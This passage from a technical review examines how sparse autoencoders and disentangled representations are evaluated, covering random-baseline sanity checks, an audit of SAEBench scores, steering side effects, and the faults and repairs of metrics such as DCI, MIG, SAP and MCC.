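In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if a score is higher for meaningful features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learned its features should easily outscore one whose features are random. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction. They built three restricted versions by fixing the encoder at random values, fixing the decoder at random values, or letting the decoder learn only within a narrow range around its random starting values.

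The results below are averages over three training runs of one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, and the probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that can use only one feature.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
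|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract's main comparison for RAVEL, 0.73 against 0.72, comes from the second row. The score can't distinguish a fully trained SAE from one whose decoder stayed near its random start, because the difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, about 0.04.

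But a direction can stay "near its random start" and still move substantially toward a real feature of the model. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could then still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a very strong resemblance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of giving a direction a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature, but a partial match may be enough to edit facts. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a real feature, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

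With a random decoder, the score was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 for changing nothing. RAVEL therefore does separate random directions from learned ones at this layer, although partly learned directions score as high as fully learned ones. The random encoder's score of 0.64 is further above the 0.5 baseline. The trained mask may be part of the reason, because a search through tens of thousands of features can find some that happen to help. Drawing the random encoder by another method gave only 0.40.

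At layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the handicapped ones between 0.49 and 0.51. None of them did appreciably better than changing nothing, so their similar scores can't show whether learned features work better than random ones at that layer. Across two or more designs, several layers and two language models, Korznikov and colleagues found a significant advantage for full training in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL.

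Besides a random SAE as a low reference point for scores, a researcher needs a dictionary known to be good as a high one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used labels to compute such a dictionary for the task of identifying which of two people receives something. They designed tests of whether a few features are enough to control the model's behaviour on this task. Even SAEs trained specifically for the task showed two faults that matter for control. In occlusion, a stronger concept hides a weaker one. In oversplitting, one concept breaks up into many features, so a researcher who edits only a few of them will miss part of the concept.

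### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's scores. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure how much the scores varied by chance. He also tracked the scores during training, since a useful score should rise as an SAE improves. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features and compared each score with the SAEs' true quality, measured as the average similarity between learned and true directions.

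As a further check, he took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that every feature kept its activations but got some other feature's direction. Anyone who steered with such an SAE would push the model in the wrong directions. The main results are:

| Score | Variation between reruns | Rank correlation with true quality | Score before and after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 features removed | 4.4% | 0.65 | 0.21 → 0.00 |
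| TPP, 10 features removed | 39% | −0.03 | 0.05 → 0.00 |
| RAVEL | 0.2% | Not testable | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Probing, 4 or 5 features | 0.3% | 0.76 | 0.86 → 0.86 |

TPP is too noisy to compare SAEs when it removes few features. With ten removed, the average score was 0.025, but the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.039 for the difference to be meaningful. With 50 removed, the variation between reruns was still 23 per cent. Removing 500 reduced this variation to 2.8 per cent, but whenever TPP removed 50 or more features, the score of every SAE that Chanin followed fell as training went on.

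SCR has a different problem in that worse SAEs can score higher than better ones. Chanin's synthetic test included an oracle SAE with the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and their exact values. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the oracle. With 500 features removed, the correlation between SCR and true quality was −0.64.

The fixed number of removals is a likely cause. In the synthetic test, the unwanted concept consists of one or two true features, so only those need to be removed from the oracle. SCR removes ten, and the other eight or nine may include some that the probe relies on. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features avoids this problem. Chanin does not test this explanation, but it would also account for the worse results with 500 removals. A fairer version might remove features one at a time and report the best result and the number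 of removals it took.

Even the correlation of 0.65 with ten removals is fragile. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed properties of the synthetic data, such as how often features are active. On real activations, SCR with ten removals fell during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The most reliable score in the audit was a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five. It varied by only 0.2 per cent between reruns and distinguished some very similar SAEs. But it is an alignment score, and shuffling the decoder left it unchanged at 0.88 because a probe uses only the features' activations, not their directions. An SAE could therefore score very well on this test and still be useless for controlling a model.

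RAVEL is the only score testing control that passed the checks applied to it. It was stable between reruns, fell sharply when Chanin shuffled the decoder, and carried some signal about the differences between four similar SAEs. The hardest check couldn't be applied to RAVEL because it uses synthetic activations, which contain no cities or languages. Passing the other checks also doesn't overturn the result from Korznikov and colleagues, since partly learned features can still get full marks on a repeatable score.

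RAVEL's stable combined score also hides variation in its two components. Across the five reruns, the standard deviation was 0.019 for Cause and 0.018 for Iso, but only 0.001 for their average. If the two had varied independently, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.013. They must have moved in opposite directions, with some runs changing the target attribute more often but also disturbing the other attributes more, and other runs doing the reverse. The combined score is therefore suitable for ranking SAEs, but someone who cares mainly about side effects should look at Iso separately and average it over several runs.

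After the audit, Matryoshka SAEs' good results on SCR and TPP are only weak evidence that they disentangle features, so that claim now depends more on their RAVEL results.

### Features that match one concept but steer several

RAVEL measures the selectivity of a whole set of features chosen using swaps. In practice, people often pick the single feature that best matches a concept and increase its activation. Mueller and colleagues did this and found that features associated with one concept often shift several concepts.

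The researchers used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and subject area (four). Because they controlled the grammar, they could make two concepts independent or set how often the two occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

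The SAEs scored high on DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. Only completeness was low, and a probe typically needed about ten features to reach its best accuracy on a concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that if steering failed, it would be because it weakly affected the intended concept.

The steering test had four steps:

1. For each value of each concept, such as past tense, find the feature whose activation correlates with it most strongly.
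2. Set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data and decode.
3. Add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that its reconstruction errors don't count as effects of steering.
4. Use probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value change.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. Mueller and colleagues compute a selectivity score from the rows of this response matrix and an independence score, which measures influence, from its columns:

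$$\text{Selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{Independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j}|S_{ji}|}$$

The sums cover only the values of other concepts, because steering towards past tense necessarily lowers the odds of present tense and that change doesn't count as a side effect. The target is not in the denominator either, so both scores can exceed 1.

The table gives averages for three kinds of SAE trained on data with almost uncorrelated concepts. A ReLU SAE penalises the total activation of its features, a Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of sentences.

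| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Steering moved the intended concepts, and the side effects were smaller than they appear from these scores, because each score divides the intended change by the sum of several off-target changes. With 11 concept values, a feature for one of them has seven to nine off-target values, so a feature that moved everything equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. A selectivity of 0.84 means that a typical off-target change was roughly 15 per cent of the intended one, and at 0.25 it was about half. The best Top-K features are therefore fairly selective, while the ReLU features would be hard to use without side effects.

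The SSAE results matter most for anyone who relies on alignment. This design has been proven to recover the true concepts under certain conditions, and its alignment scores stayed steady even when two concepts always occurred together in the training data. But on Pythia it was no more selective than the basic ReLU design. A correlation of 0.9 between concepts in the training data had no consistent effect on steering. For Top-K SAEs, selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

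Each feature moved several concepts when steered, but these side effects did not come from features interfering with each other inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested for interference by steering two features together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, at strengths from a tenth of a feature's maximum to five times that maximum.

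The toy driver model works the same way. Each unit increase in its gaze slice adds 0.5 to the steering measure, whatever the steering slice's value. Additive side effects like this are predictable, so a user can cancel them. Raising the gaze slice by 1 and lowering the steering slice by 0.5 raises the gaze measure by 0.9 and leaves the steering measure unchanged. The same correction might work in a language model, but only for concepts whose side effects somebody has measured.

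Steering could be more selective than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, five times the maximum is far outside the range that occurs in ordinary text. Second, the feature that best detects a concept may not be the best one for controlling it. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. If so, choosing features by correlation would regularly pick the wrong ones, and a good alignment score would be weak evidence of control even for a perfect SAE.

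### Making feature directions nearly orthogonal

If two feature directions overlap, pushing along one also pushes along the other. Suppose both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 units of the first raises the reading along the second by 3. In general, adding $\delta$ units of feature $j$, with direction $f_j$, changes the reading of feature $k$ by

$$\Delta_k = \delta\,\langle f_j, f_k\rangle$$

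where the angle brackets stand for the cosine similarity. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove, for a simplified linear model, that the error in the output after an intervention has an upper bound that shrinks as these overlaps do. They therefore trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap.

The penalty can't remove all overlap, because the SAE has 65,536 features and the activations have only 2,304 dimensions. The typical similarity between two features must be at least about 0.02, by a standard result on packing directions into a space. Each overlap of that size is harmless, but thousands can add up if many features are read at once.

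Miller and colleagues inserted the SAE into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, fixed its directions, and then used a set of maths problems to adjust the rest of the model to work with it. They found 12 features that stood for men's first names and 30 problems about a man doing something. Whenever a name's feature became active, they switched it off and added another name's feature. Trying every pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 swaps.

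With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The model solved about as many problems either way. This is good evidence that less overlap makes the intended change more reliable, but weaker evidence that it reduces side effects. A man's name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so even a fairly clumsy swap might leave the solution intact.

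Two other metrics measure side effects more directly. The first is how much of the original answer's wording survives the swap in the same order. It rose only from 76.3 to 77.3 per cent with the strongest penalty, and fell to 74.6 and 73.0 per cent with two weaker ones. The second is the difference between the features active in the two answers. It fell slightly with the strongest penalty, from 0.222 to 0.214, but rose to 0.254 and 0.235 with the weaker ones. If overlap were the main source of side effects, both metrics should have improved steadily as the penalty increased.

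The results from Mueller and colleagues suggest why they didn't. Orthogonal directions separate features at the layer where the researcher intervenes, but changing the SAE's geometry alone would not stop later layers from using one feature for several purposes, just as the driver model's decoder uses the gaze slice to compute steering.

### Steering several attributes at the right time

Side effects become harder to control when a user sets several attributes at once, for example by asking for a positive review about sport. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) examines this problem in diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine every position over many steps. Existing methods steer with the same strength at every step. According to Zhou and colleagues, this makes the text worse and increases cross-attribute interference, meaning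 shifts in attributes that the user didn't choose.

They trained SAEs on four such models, of 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and recorded when the features for each attribute became active. In MDLM, sentiment features took 23 per cent of the steps to complete half of their growth, while topic features took 2 per cent. Steering the topic after that point mostly damages text whose topic is already settled. Topic features also separated their two classes two to three times as sharply as sentiment features, so steering both with equal strength changed the topic too much and the sentiment too little.

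Their method pushes hardest while an attribute is forming and adjusts the strength for each attribute separately. A short calculation shows how much the timing could matter. Divide the steps into $N$ equal blocks, and let $f_b$ be the share of an attribute's growth that happens in block $b$. If a push has an effect in proportion to $f_b$, and the damage to the text grows with the square of the push and is the same in every block, the best schedule makes each push proportional to $f_b$. For the same total damage, its effect exceeds that of constant steering by a factor of

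$$\rho = \sqrt{N\sum_{b=1}^{N} f_b^2}$$

In MDLM, 71 per cent of the growth in topic features happened in the first of eight blocks. If the rest was spread evenly, $\rho$ is about 2, so the schedule would have about twice the effect of constant steering for the same loss of text quality. For an attribute that forms at a constant rate, $\rho$ is 1 and the schedule has no advantage. Across seven steering tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that their schedule consistently balanced control and text quality better than constant steering.

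To steer several attributes together, they add the changes for each one, on the grounds that the attributes use almost entirely separate sets of features. Separate features make it easier to set each attribute's strength independently, but steering them can still change other concepts. Most of the features that Mueller and colleagues steered changed concepts they were not supposed to, even though their effects were also separate and additive. A user who steers sentiment and topic together would still have to check that the text's style, and anything else meant to stay the same, had not changed.

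## Testing the scores on representations built by hand

Chanin built his synthetic data and knew its true features, so he could show that some scores were wrong. Researchers have tested the older scores in a similar way. They compute each code from the factor values with a formula instead of learning it, so they know in advance how modular, compact and explicit it is. If a perfectly modular code then gets a poor modularity score, they can rule out the training and the data as the cause.

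These tests use codes but no decoders, so they can check the alignment scores and the scores that hold factors of the data fixed, but not the selectivity or influence scores, which need a decoder to produce behaviour.

### Spoiling a perfect code in one way at a time

Carbonneau and colleagues built codes for eight independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They drew 20,000 examples, sorted values into ten bins where a score required it, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Their perfect code copies the eight factors into eight dimensions.

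The first test replaces a growing share $\alpha$ of each dimension with random noise $n$:

$$c = (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha\,n$$

Explicitness should fall steadily as $\alpha$ rises, but modularity and compactness should stay high because each dimension still carries only its own factor. DCI, Z-diff and Z-min were fairly robust to the noise. Scores based on mutual information fell at much lower $\alpha$, because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins. With only noise left, most scores were close to 0, but DCI with a lasso still gave more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. A lasso fitted to noise gives a few dimensions small weights, and the DCI formulas depend on how unevenly the weights are spread, not on their size.

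The second test mixes the factors gradually. Each dimension contains a share $1-\alpha$ of its own factor and $\alpha$ of a neighbouring one, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every dimension carries two factors equally. Z-diff was still perfect there, as it was for the evenly mixed code described earlier. MIG and SAP fell to 0, the same value they would give if every dimension mixed all eight factors. DCI distinguishes these two cases, since with R² as the importance its formula gives $1 - \log_8 2 = 0.67$ when each dimension mixes two factors and 0 when each mixes all eight.

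The "known" quality of a constructed code also needs checking. Carbonneau and colleagues treat explicitness as perfect throughout the mixing test, which is correct at every value of $\alpha$ except the one that mixes the factors exactly equally. Because the eight factors form a ring, the alternating sum of the code's dimensions (the first minus the second plus the third, and so on) is always zero at that value. The code then holds only seven independent numbers, and a linear regression can recover at most seven eighths of each factor's variance.

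The third group of tests uses the duplicated and sine–cosine codes mentioned earlier, which are perfectly modular and explicit but not compact. This table gives a fuller set of results:

| Score | Angle as sine and cosine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI modularity, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI compactness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI modularity, lasso | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
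| DCI explicitness, lasso | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIG-sup | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The angle gets a SAP of 0.6 only because of the shapes of the sine and cosine curves. Over a full turn, the sine has a linear R² of 0.61 with the angle and the cosine has an R² of 0, so the sine appears to encode the angle alone, although recovering the angle requires both.

In the fourth test, each dimension still determines its factor exactly, but the relationship is bent gradually from a straight line into a steep tangent curve. SAP and the explicitness score from the lasso fell because they assume a straight line. Many scores that rely on bins fell too. At the extreme setting, about 97 per cent of the examples land in the two middle bins of ten. The binned code has an entropy of about 1.2 bits while the factor has 3.3, so MIG can't exceed 0.37, although the code should score 1. Bins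 with equal numbers of examples would avoid the problem here, since the curve always rises.

The fifth test keeps the code perfect but measures only some of the eight factors. Z-max, the Interventional Robustness Score, MIG-sup and the Modularity score all fell, although the code had not changed. For example, if a researcher measures only four factors, half of the dimensions match no measured factor, and MIG-sup drops to 0.5 if it counts them. This fault matters for the driver model because its six subskills probably don't capture every difference between drivers.

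Carbonneau and colleagues also compared scores from smaller samples with scores from 100,000 examples. Most scores were already close with 1,000 examples, which is about ten times the number of drivers in the racing study. Z-max and a score that averages many one-against-the-rest classifiers needed far more examples.

They conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice. It measures the three properties separately, handles curved relationships without bins, and gives little weight to dimensions that hold none of the measured factors. They also note that the forest needs careful tuning, because one that overfits makes explicitness look too high and the other two properties too low. The tuning takes time, and this score required by far the most computation. It also needs more data than some of the others. Eastwood and colleagues got high disentanglement for raw pixels with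 a random forest, which is another reason for caution.

### Codes designed to fool a particular score

Sepliarskaia and colleagues argue that a score should be high for every code that has the property it measures and low for every code that lacks it. They looked for individual codes for which a score fails this test. They found two counterexamples each for DCI and SAP, in addition to the mixed codes that Z-diff and Z-min scored incorrectly.

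Their first code for DCI has 11 dimensions and 11 factors. For each dimension, 80 per cent of the importance is for its own factor and 2 per cent is for each of the other ten. They consider this code disentangled, but its disentanglement score is only 0.60. If the remaining 20 per cent all went to a single other factor, the score would be 0.79. DCI therefore penalises spread-out leakage more than concentrated leakage, and a user who mainly fears one strong side effect might want the opposite.

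The second code has two dimensions with these importances:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

This code contains almost no information about the second factor, but its disentanglement score is 0.957 because the clean first dimension has 91 per cent of the weight. The informativeness score would show that the second factor is mostly missing, so a researcher would misjudge the code only if they reported disentanglement without informativeness.

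SAP fails on curved relationships. If a factor $v$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 and the code stores $v^{15}$, nothing is lost, but the linear R² is

$$\frac{(1/17)^2}{(1/3)(1/31)} = 0.32$$

and so is SAP. For the opposite error, Sepliarskaia and colleagues stored two factors in dimensions of their own and added a third dimension, $v_1^{25} + v_2^{25}$, that mixes them. They report a SAP of 0.98. An exact calculation gives 0.90, which is still far too high for a code that stores each factor in two places.

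*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) describes two further faults. The first arises when the same dimension is the best predictor of two factors. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. The first dimension of a code is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 with equal probability for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy. The second dimension is noise.

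If the second dimension is improved so that it predicts shape with 70 per cent accuracy, the code comes closer to having one dimension for each factor. Yet MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13, because the runner-up for shape is now stronger, and SAP falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Mahon and colleagues count this as an error, which it is if MIG is supposed to measure disentanglement in general. But MIG measures compactness, and the change has made the code less compact. They also report a fall in DCI, but their figure is an average of two of its components. When these are scored separately, with accuracy above chance as the importance, completeness falls from 1 to 0.50 and disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.17, which correctly reflects the change.

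Their second fault, which is harder to excuse, is that they miss information encoded jointly by several dimensions. Suppose one dimension encodes whether an object is a circle. Two other dimensions are each randomly 0 or 1, but they differ exactly when the object is a circle. Neither of these two carries any information about shape on its own, but together they determine it. A table of pairwise associations shows only the first dimension encoding shape, and MIG is a perfect 1.

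### Factors that depend on one another

Counterexamples show that a score can fail, but they don't show when to expect failure. In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues tried to predict the failures by sorting test cases along two axes. One axis is how the true factors relate to one another, and the other is how the code stores them.

They illustrate the first axis with a current flowing through a resistor. Sensors record four factors: temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. Two physical laws connect them:

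$$R = R_0\,(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)), \qquad V = IR$$

where $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$ and $\alpha$ describes the material. Someone who knows the temperature and the current can work out the other two, so there are four factors but only two degrees of freedom.

| Relationship between factors | Example in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Independent | Separate sources set temperature and current |
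| Correlated | A thermostat links temperature and current |
| One factor fixes another | Temperature fixes resistance |
| Several factors together fix another | Current and resistance fix voltage |

On the second axis, a code may store each factor in its own dimension, possibly rescaled or transformed nonlinearly, or it may mix the factors. It may also have too few or too many dimensions for the factors. Extra dimensions can hold copies of factors, more mixtures, or parts of a factor that are useful only together.

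Joshi and colleagues want a score to have four properties:

1. It does not depend on how strongly the factors are correlated.
2. It is perfect if the code recovers every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one of these is missing.
3. It does not change when a code has extra dimensions but recovers the same factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for a code unrelated to the factors.

None of the scores they tested has all four. Most of their experiments used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds, and led to these verdicts:

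| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra dimensions | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |

The failure of MCC on correlated factors follows from a short calculation. Let two factors have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the code mix them:

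$$c_1 = v_1 + \varepsilon v_2, \qquad c_2 = \varepsilon v_1 + v_2, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

The covariance of $c_1$ and $v_1$ is $1 + \varepsilon\rho$, and the variance of $c_1$ is $1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho$. The correlation $r$ between them is therefore

$$r = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - r^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\rho^2)}{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}$$

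By symmetry, $c_2$ has the same correlation with $v_2$. This pairing is the best one, so MCC equals $r$. As $\rho$ approaches 1 or $-1$, the term $1-\rho^2$ goes to zero and MCC goes to 1, however strong the mixing is. With the mixture fixed at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.98 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.95.

When two factors are almost the same, a mixture of them is almost the same as either, so a mixed dimension can score near 1. Whether that score is wrong depends on what the user wants. Among drivers whose steering and gaze rise together, the mixed dimension predicts steering well. But it would stop doing so for drivers who had trained only their gaze, and it would mislead anyone who assumed it represented steering alone.

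MIG, by contrast, scores a perfect code too low. With five or more factors, its score for such a code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose to 0.99. DCI disentanglement depended less on the correlation but was close to 0 even for moderately mixed codes, so it could hardly separate a flawed code from a useless one. R² was unaffected by the correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for correlated factors. But linear R² is also perfect for a completely mixed code, so their advice suits a researcher who only needs to know whether the code contains the information.

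### Missing factors and surplus dimensions

MCC can also stay high when a representation has lost most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues built representations that kept only some of ten independent factors, each in its own dimension. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one factor left, because it averages over matched pairs and an absent factor has no pair. R² fell in proportion, to about 0.5 with five factors left.

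Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement also tends to 1, because no dimension predicts a missing factor, so that factor's importances are all close to zero. In one of their experiments, however, the score fell steadily as they removed factors. This is probably because common versions of DCI scale each factor's importances to add up to 1, which inflates the noise in a missing factor's column until it counts as much as a factor that is present. For example, if five of ten factors are missing and their importances are spread evenly over the five remaining dimensions, disentanglement is 0.35, even though each dimension encodes only one factor.

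When the second factor was the cube of the first, a code could omit it without losing information, and R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1. But when a factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, no score could distinguish omitting it from losing information. A code that kept temperature and current would lose no information about the circuit, but R² and DCI would be lower. MCC would not, but only because missing factors never lower it.

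Extra dimensions can raise DCI scores without improving the code. Joshi and colleagues stored five factors in a growing number of linear mixtures. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many dimensions as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

Chance probably explains much of the rise. When dimensions are random mixtures of five independent factors, the best of seven typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with any given factor, and the best of 50 about 0.9. A predictor can use these few dimensions and largely ignore the rest, which then get little weight in the score. The higher score reflects the existence of some nearly pure dimensions and doesn't mean that a typical dimension represents one factor. Sparse autoencoders have tens of thousands of features, so there are far more chances for a feature to match a factor by luck.

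MCC has the opposite problem when a code spreads each factor over several dimensions. Although the factors remained fully recoverable, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI stayed near 1.

### How noise gets a high MCC

Joshi and colleagues also scored codes made of random numbers. With as many dimensions as factors, and half as many dimensions as samples, MCC was about 0.83. It is vulnerable to noise because it searches for the largest correlations:

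1. Across $n$ samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is zero on average but has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
2. For each factor, the matching can choose among $m$ dimensions. The largest of $m$ chance correlations is about $\sqrt{2\ln m / n}$.
3. MCC uses absolute values, so positive and negative correlations can't cancel out, and the average over factors is about as large.

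With 10 dimensions and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48, the value Joshi and colleagues list for this ratio. They attribute the gap between 0.48 and 0.83 to the approximation, which is poor for small samples. But a more exact calculation for normally distributed values gives about 0.42 for the largest of ten chance correlations. Searching for the best match therefore explains why noise scores well above zero, but it accounts for only about half of the 0.83.

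The formula also doesn't support Joshi and colleagues' rule of thumb to distrust MCC when the dimensions number more than a tenth of the samples. The number of samples matters much more than the ratio. The formula gives 0.48 for 10 dimensions with 20 samples but 0.05 for 4,096 dimensions with 8,192 samples, though the ratio is the same.

R² stayed near 0 for noise because Joshi and colleagues computed it on samples they had not used to fit the regression, and chance patterns don't repeat in new samples.

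### Repairs

Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed a replacement, now called DCIMIG, that penalises missing factors. It matches each dimension to the factor with which it has the most mutual information, then subtracts from that amount the dimension's mutual information with its second-best factor. Each factor is assigned the largest difference among the dimensions matched to it, or 0 if there are none. The score is the sum of these values divided by the total entropy of the factors, so a code that perfectly captures five of ten factors with equal entropy, each in its own dimension, gets 0.5. But DCIMIG still uses bins, and in tests by Carbonneau and colleagues it was vulnerable to noise and curved relationships.

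Mahon and colleagues address the two faults with separate scores. Single-neuron classification matches each factor with a different dimension, as MCC does, and then measures how accurately that dimension alone predicts the factor. In the example with coloured shapes, this score correctly rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Neuron knockout removes the matched dimension and measures how much accuracy a neural network loses when it predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. The loss is small if those dimensions hold the factor in a hidden combination, because the network can still predict it. But the loss is also small if the factors are correlated or if the code contains a harmless copy of the removed dimension, so a low knockout score doesn't establish that there is a hidden combination.

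*Partial information decomposition* can separate some of these cases. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, split the information about a factor $v$ between one dimension $c$ and the rest of the code, $r$. Unique information is available from only one of the two, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information is available only from both together. For a yes-or-no factor with one bit of entropy, the three kinds look like this:

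| How the code stores the factor | $I(v;c)$ | $I(v;r)$ | $I(v;c,r)$ | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In $c$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| In $c$, with a copy in $r$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| In whether $c$ and another dimension differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Researchers disagree about how to define the three quantities exactly, but any definition that satisfies the basic identities must respect certain limits. Tokui and Sato build their score, UniBound, from the lower limit on unique information:

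$$\text{UniBound} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_j)}\max_i\big[I(v_j;c_i) - I(v_j;c_{\setminus i})\big]_+$$

Here $c_{\setminus i}$ is the whole code except dimension $i$, and the plus sign turns negative values into 0. MIG subtracts only the information in the most informative other dimension. In the example where two dimensions jointly reveal whether an object is a circle, shape scores 0 under UniBound and 1 under MIG. Tokui and Sato added entanglement to disentangled codes and confirmed that UniBound responds to such faults.

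UniBound also gives 0 to a code that contains a plain copy of every factor, so it is a very strict test of compactness. The full decomposition is more useful because it shows whether the problem is redundancy or synergy. Computing it requires mutual information with many dimensions at once, which Tokui and Sato calculate from the probability distribution that an encoder assigns to each input. The driver model has no such encoder, so a researcher would have to estimate the mutual information from 95 codes.

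The Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI) is mainly a repair for bins. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, estimate mutual information with a small neural network instead. They divide each dimension's information about a factor by the whole code's information about it, which gives the entries $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of a row or column. The score compares the largest entry, $a_*$, with the others:

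$$\text{Exclusivity} = a_* - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq *} a_i^2}$$

Julka and colleagues repeated the tests for noise, mixing and curved relationships with six factors. EDI's modularity and compactness scores stayed at 1 however curved the relationship became, and were more stable under noise than DCI's. EDI's running time grew in proportion to the number of samples, whereas DCI with a powerful predictor became much slower. EDI's explicitness score needed more samples than its modularity and compactness scores.

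They also claim, on weaker evidence, that EDI is better calibrated. For a compact code with low modularity, EDI's modularity score was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for DCI and 0.75 for the Modularity score, and they prefer the lowest value. These numbers closely match what the formulas give when one dimension carries two factors and another carries a third. Because the second dimension carries only one factor, a score of 0 would be wrong, and the test doesn't show that 0.43 is more accurate than 0.57.

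Correlated factors need a different approach. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, which uses statistical tests to check whether each dimension is still related to each factor once all the other factors are known. In the earlier fruit example, a dimension that stores only type also predicts colour, but among bananas alone it doesn't help predict colour. The test therefore correctly finds no link to colour.

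The researcher writes down the expected links as a table of zeros and ones, $V$, fills a second table, $W$, with the test results, and counts the disagreements:

$$\text{T-MEX} = \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big(V_{ij} \neq W_{ij}\big)$$

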